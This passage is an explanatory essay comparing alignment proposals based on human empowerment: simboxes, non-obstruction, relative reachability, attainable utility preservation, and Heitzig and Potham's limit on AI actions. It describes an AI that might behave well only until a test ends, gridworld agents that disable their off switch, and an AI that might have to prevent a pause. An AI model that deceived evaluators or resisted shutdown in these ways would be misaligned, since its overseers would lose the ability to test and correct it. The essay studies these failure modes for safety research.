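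Cannell proposes using "simboxes", sealed simulated worlds where the two kinds of AI might reveal their differences sooner, and tools for examining what happens inside a neural network. Such tests could expose some selfish systems. But if researchers keep an AI from learning that its world is a simulation, they can't be sure how it will behave once it knows about computers and its real situation. If it finds out during the test, it may behave well until the test is over.

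Developers would also have to give the AI this goal. In the discussion of *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, Byrnes separates three claims: that an AI would learn a robust concept of empowerment, that training could make it want to maximise human empowerment in that sense, and that this would be good. He used the pet turtle to question the first. On the second, he says he will remain very concerned until someone shows him the exact training signal, and he doesn't expect any signal he can think of to produce a pure desire to empower people.

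Cannell's best guess is to copy what he thinks the brain does. A simple inborn detector responds to roughly the right things, and the brain uses it to find the more accurate concept that it learns later. He calls this guess vague, and adds that anyone building a selfish AI would face the same difficulty. But the selfish case may be easier, because an AI in training constantly gets feedback on whether its own actions worked, while it may get little reliable feedback on whether another person has become more able to run their life.

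Heitzig and Potham's design avoids part of this problem. Its planner calculates human power from an explicit model of the world, so developers don't have to train the AI to pursue it. They still have to train an accurate world model.

### Empowerment as a limit

Designers could instead give an AI some other task and use people's power to limit what it may do. Turner's *Non-Obstruction*, an essay from 2020, gives a simple version of the idea. An AI is non-obstructive for a set of goals if, for every goal in the set, people would do at least as well with the AI switched on as with it off:

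V(goal, AI on) ≥ V(goal, AI off)

Here V is how well people would do at the goal if they had it. Suppose that without the AI, someone has a 60 per cent chance of attaining each of two goals. If the AI raises one chance to 100 per cent and lowers the other to 50, the average rises to 75, but the AI has obstructed the second goal.

This condition deals well with people who want to use up their options. The traveller could settle on the island without the AI, so an AI that kept them in the passport office would be obstructing them. Turner uses the condition to explain why corrigibility is valuable. People who can redirect an AI can still pursue whichever goal turns out to be theirs. But people's goals conflict. If the set includes a burglar's goals, the AI can't help anyone fit better locks without obstructing the burglar.

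Two older methods limit side effects by measuring what the AI itself can do. Relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues introduced in 2018, penalises an AI for making states of the world harder to reach than they would have been if it had never acted. Attainable utility preservation, from Turner's dissertation *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, gives the AI a set of extra goals, often random ones, and penalises it for changing how well it could pursue them:

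reward = task reward − λ × average |value after acting − value after doing nothing|

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a robot can push a crate into a left-hand corner, where it will stay permanently. The robot's extra goals are to have the crate in the left corner and to have it in the right corner, and each is worth 10 if the robot does nothing. Pushing the crate left raises the first value to 12 and lowers the second to 0, so the average size of the change is 6. With λ at 0.5, the push carries a 3-point penalty, and the robot will go round the crate unless pushing it earns more than 3 extra points.

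The penalty covers gains as well as losses because an AI that avoids shutdown gains ability. In Turner's tests, the full method got the best result in all five small gridworlds, including one where the robot had to leave its off switch alone even though it would then be shut down before reaching its goal. An ordinary robot got the best result in only two. A version that penalised only losses disabled the off switch, and so did relative reachability.

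Another version failed that test because it looked only one step ahead. The robot had two steps in which to disable the switch, so if it did nothing on the first, it could still disable the switch on the second. Disabling the switch immediately therefore seemed to make little difference. The penalty calculated from an extra goal of staying switched on was 1 point, when it should have been about 250.

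Turner then tried the method in SafeLife, a much larger game in which a player can easily destroy patterns of living cells. The program used a single extra goal, which it had generated from random exploration. Across four tasks, it caused about 28 to 75 per cent of the side effects caused by a program trained in the ordinary way. It earned 11 per cent more reward on the hardest task but less on another, and it stopped moving when the penalty was too strong.

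Neither method protects people's power directly. If a robot locks a person out of a room and only the robot can open the door, the robot can still reach every state it could reach before, but the person can't. Attainable utility preservation may be more useful for stopping the AI from gaining power. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues similarly considered penalising an AI for its own empowerment, but Turner objects that the result can jump when the horizon changes.

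Heitzig and Potham (2026) propose that an AI help whoever it is working for, within a limit based on people's power. The AI may take an action only if the total penalty it expects afterwards is no higher than it would be if human power stayed at its present level forever.

| Limit | Whose ability it measures | What the AI compares its action with |
|---|---|---|
| Relative reachability | The AI's | Never having acted |
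| Attainable utility preservation | The AI's | Doing nothing now |
| Non-obstruction | People's | People managing without the AI |
| Heitzig and Potham's limit | People's | Constant human power |

Comparing actions with constant power brings the spending problem back. Ruth has 4 bits of power, and her trip would leave her with 3 for twelve months. With a discount factor of 0.99, the total penalty is 6.25 if her power stays constant and 6.96 if she takes the trip. The AI therefore couldn't book the trip for her unless it expected her to gain enough power later to make up the difference. If she were going to book it herself whatever the AI did, the AI might have no permitted action. Heitzig and Potham warn that such limits can be impossible to satisfy.

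The present level also changes, so if the AI's forecasts were too optimistic by 0.01 bits per decision, it could reduce people's power by 10 bits over 1,000 decisions while predicting each time that it would stay within the limit.

The comparison also affects whether the AI can accept a pause. Under attainable utility preservation, doing nothing never brings a penalty, so the AI can always let people switch it off. Under Heitzig and Potham's limit, it might have to prevent a pause that would leave people with less power than they have now. Doing nothing isn't always safe either, because an AI that is flying a plane can't just stop. The more people depend on an AI, the more its designers need to plan in advance how it will hand over control when someone has to switch it off.
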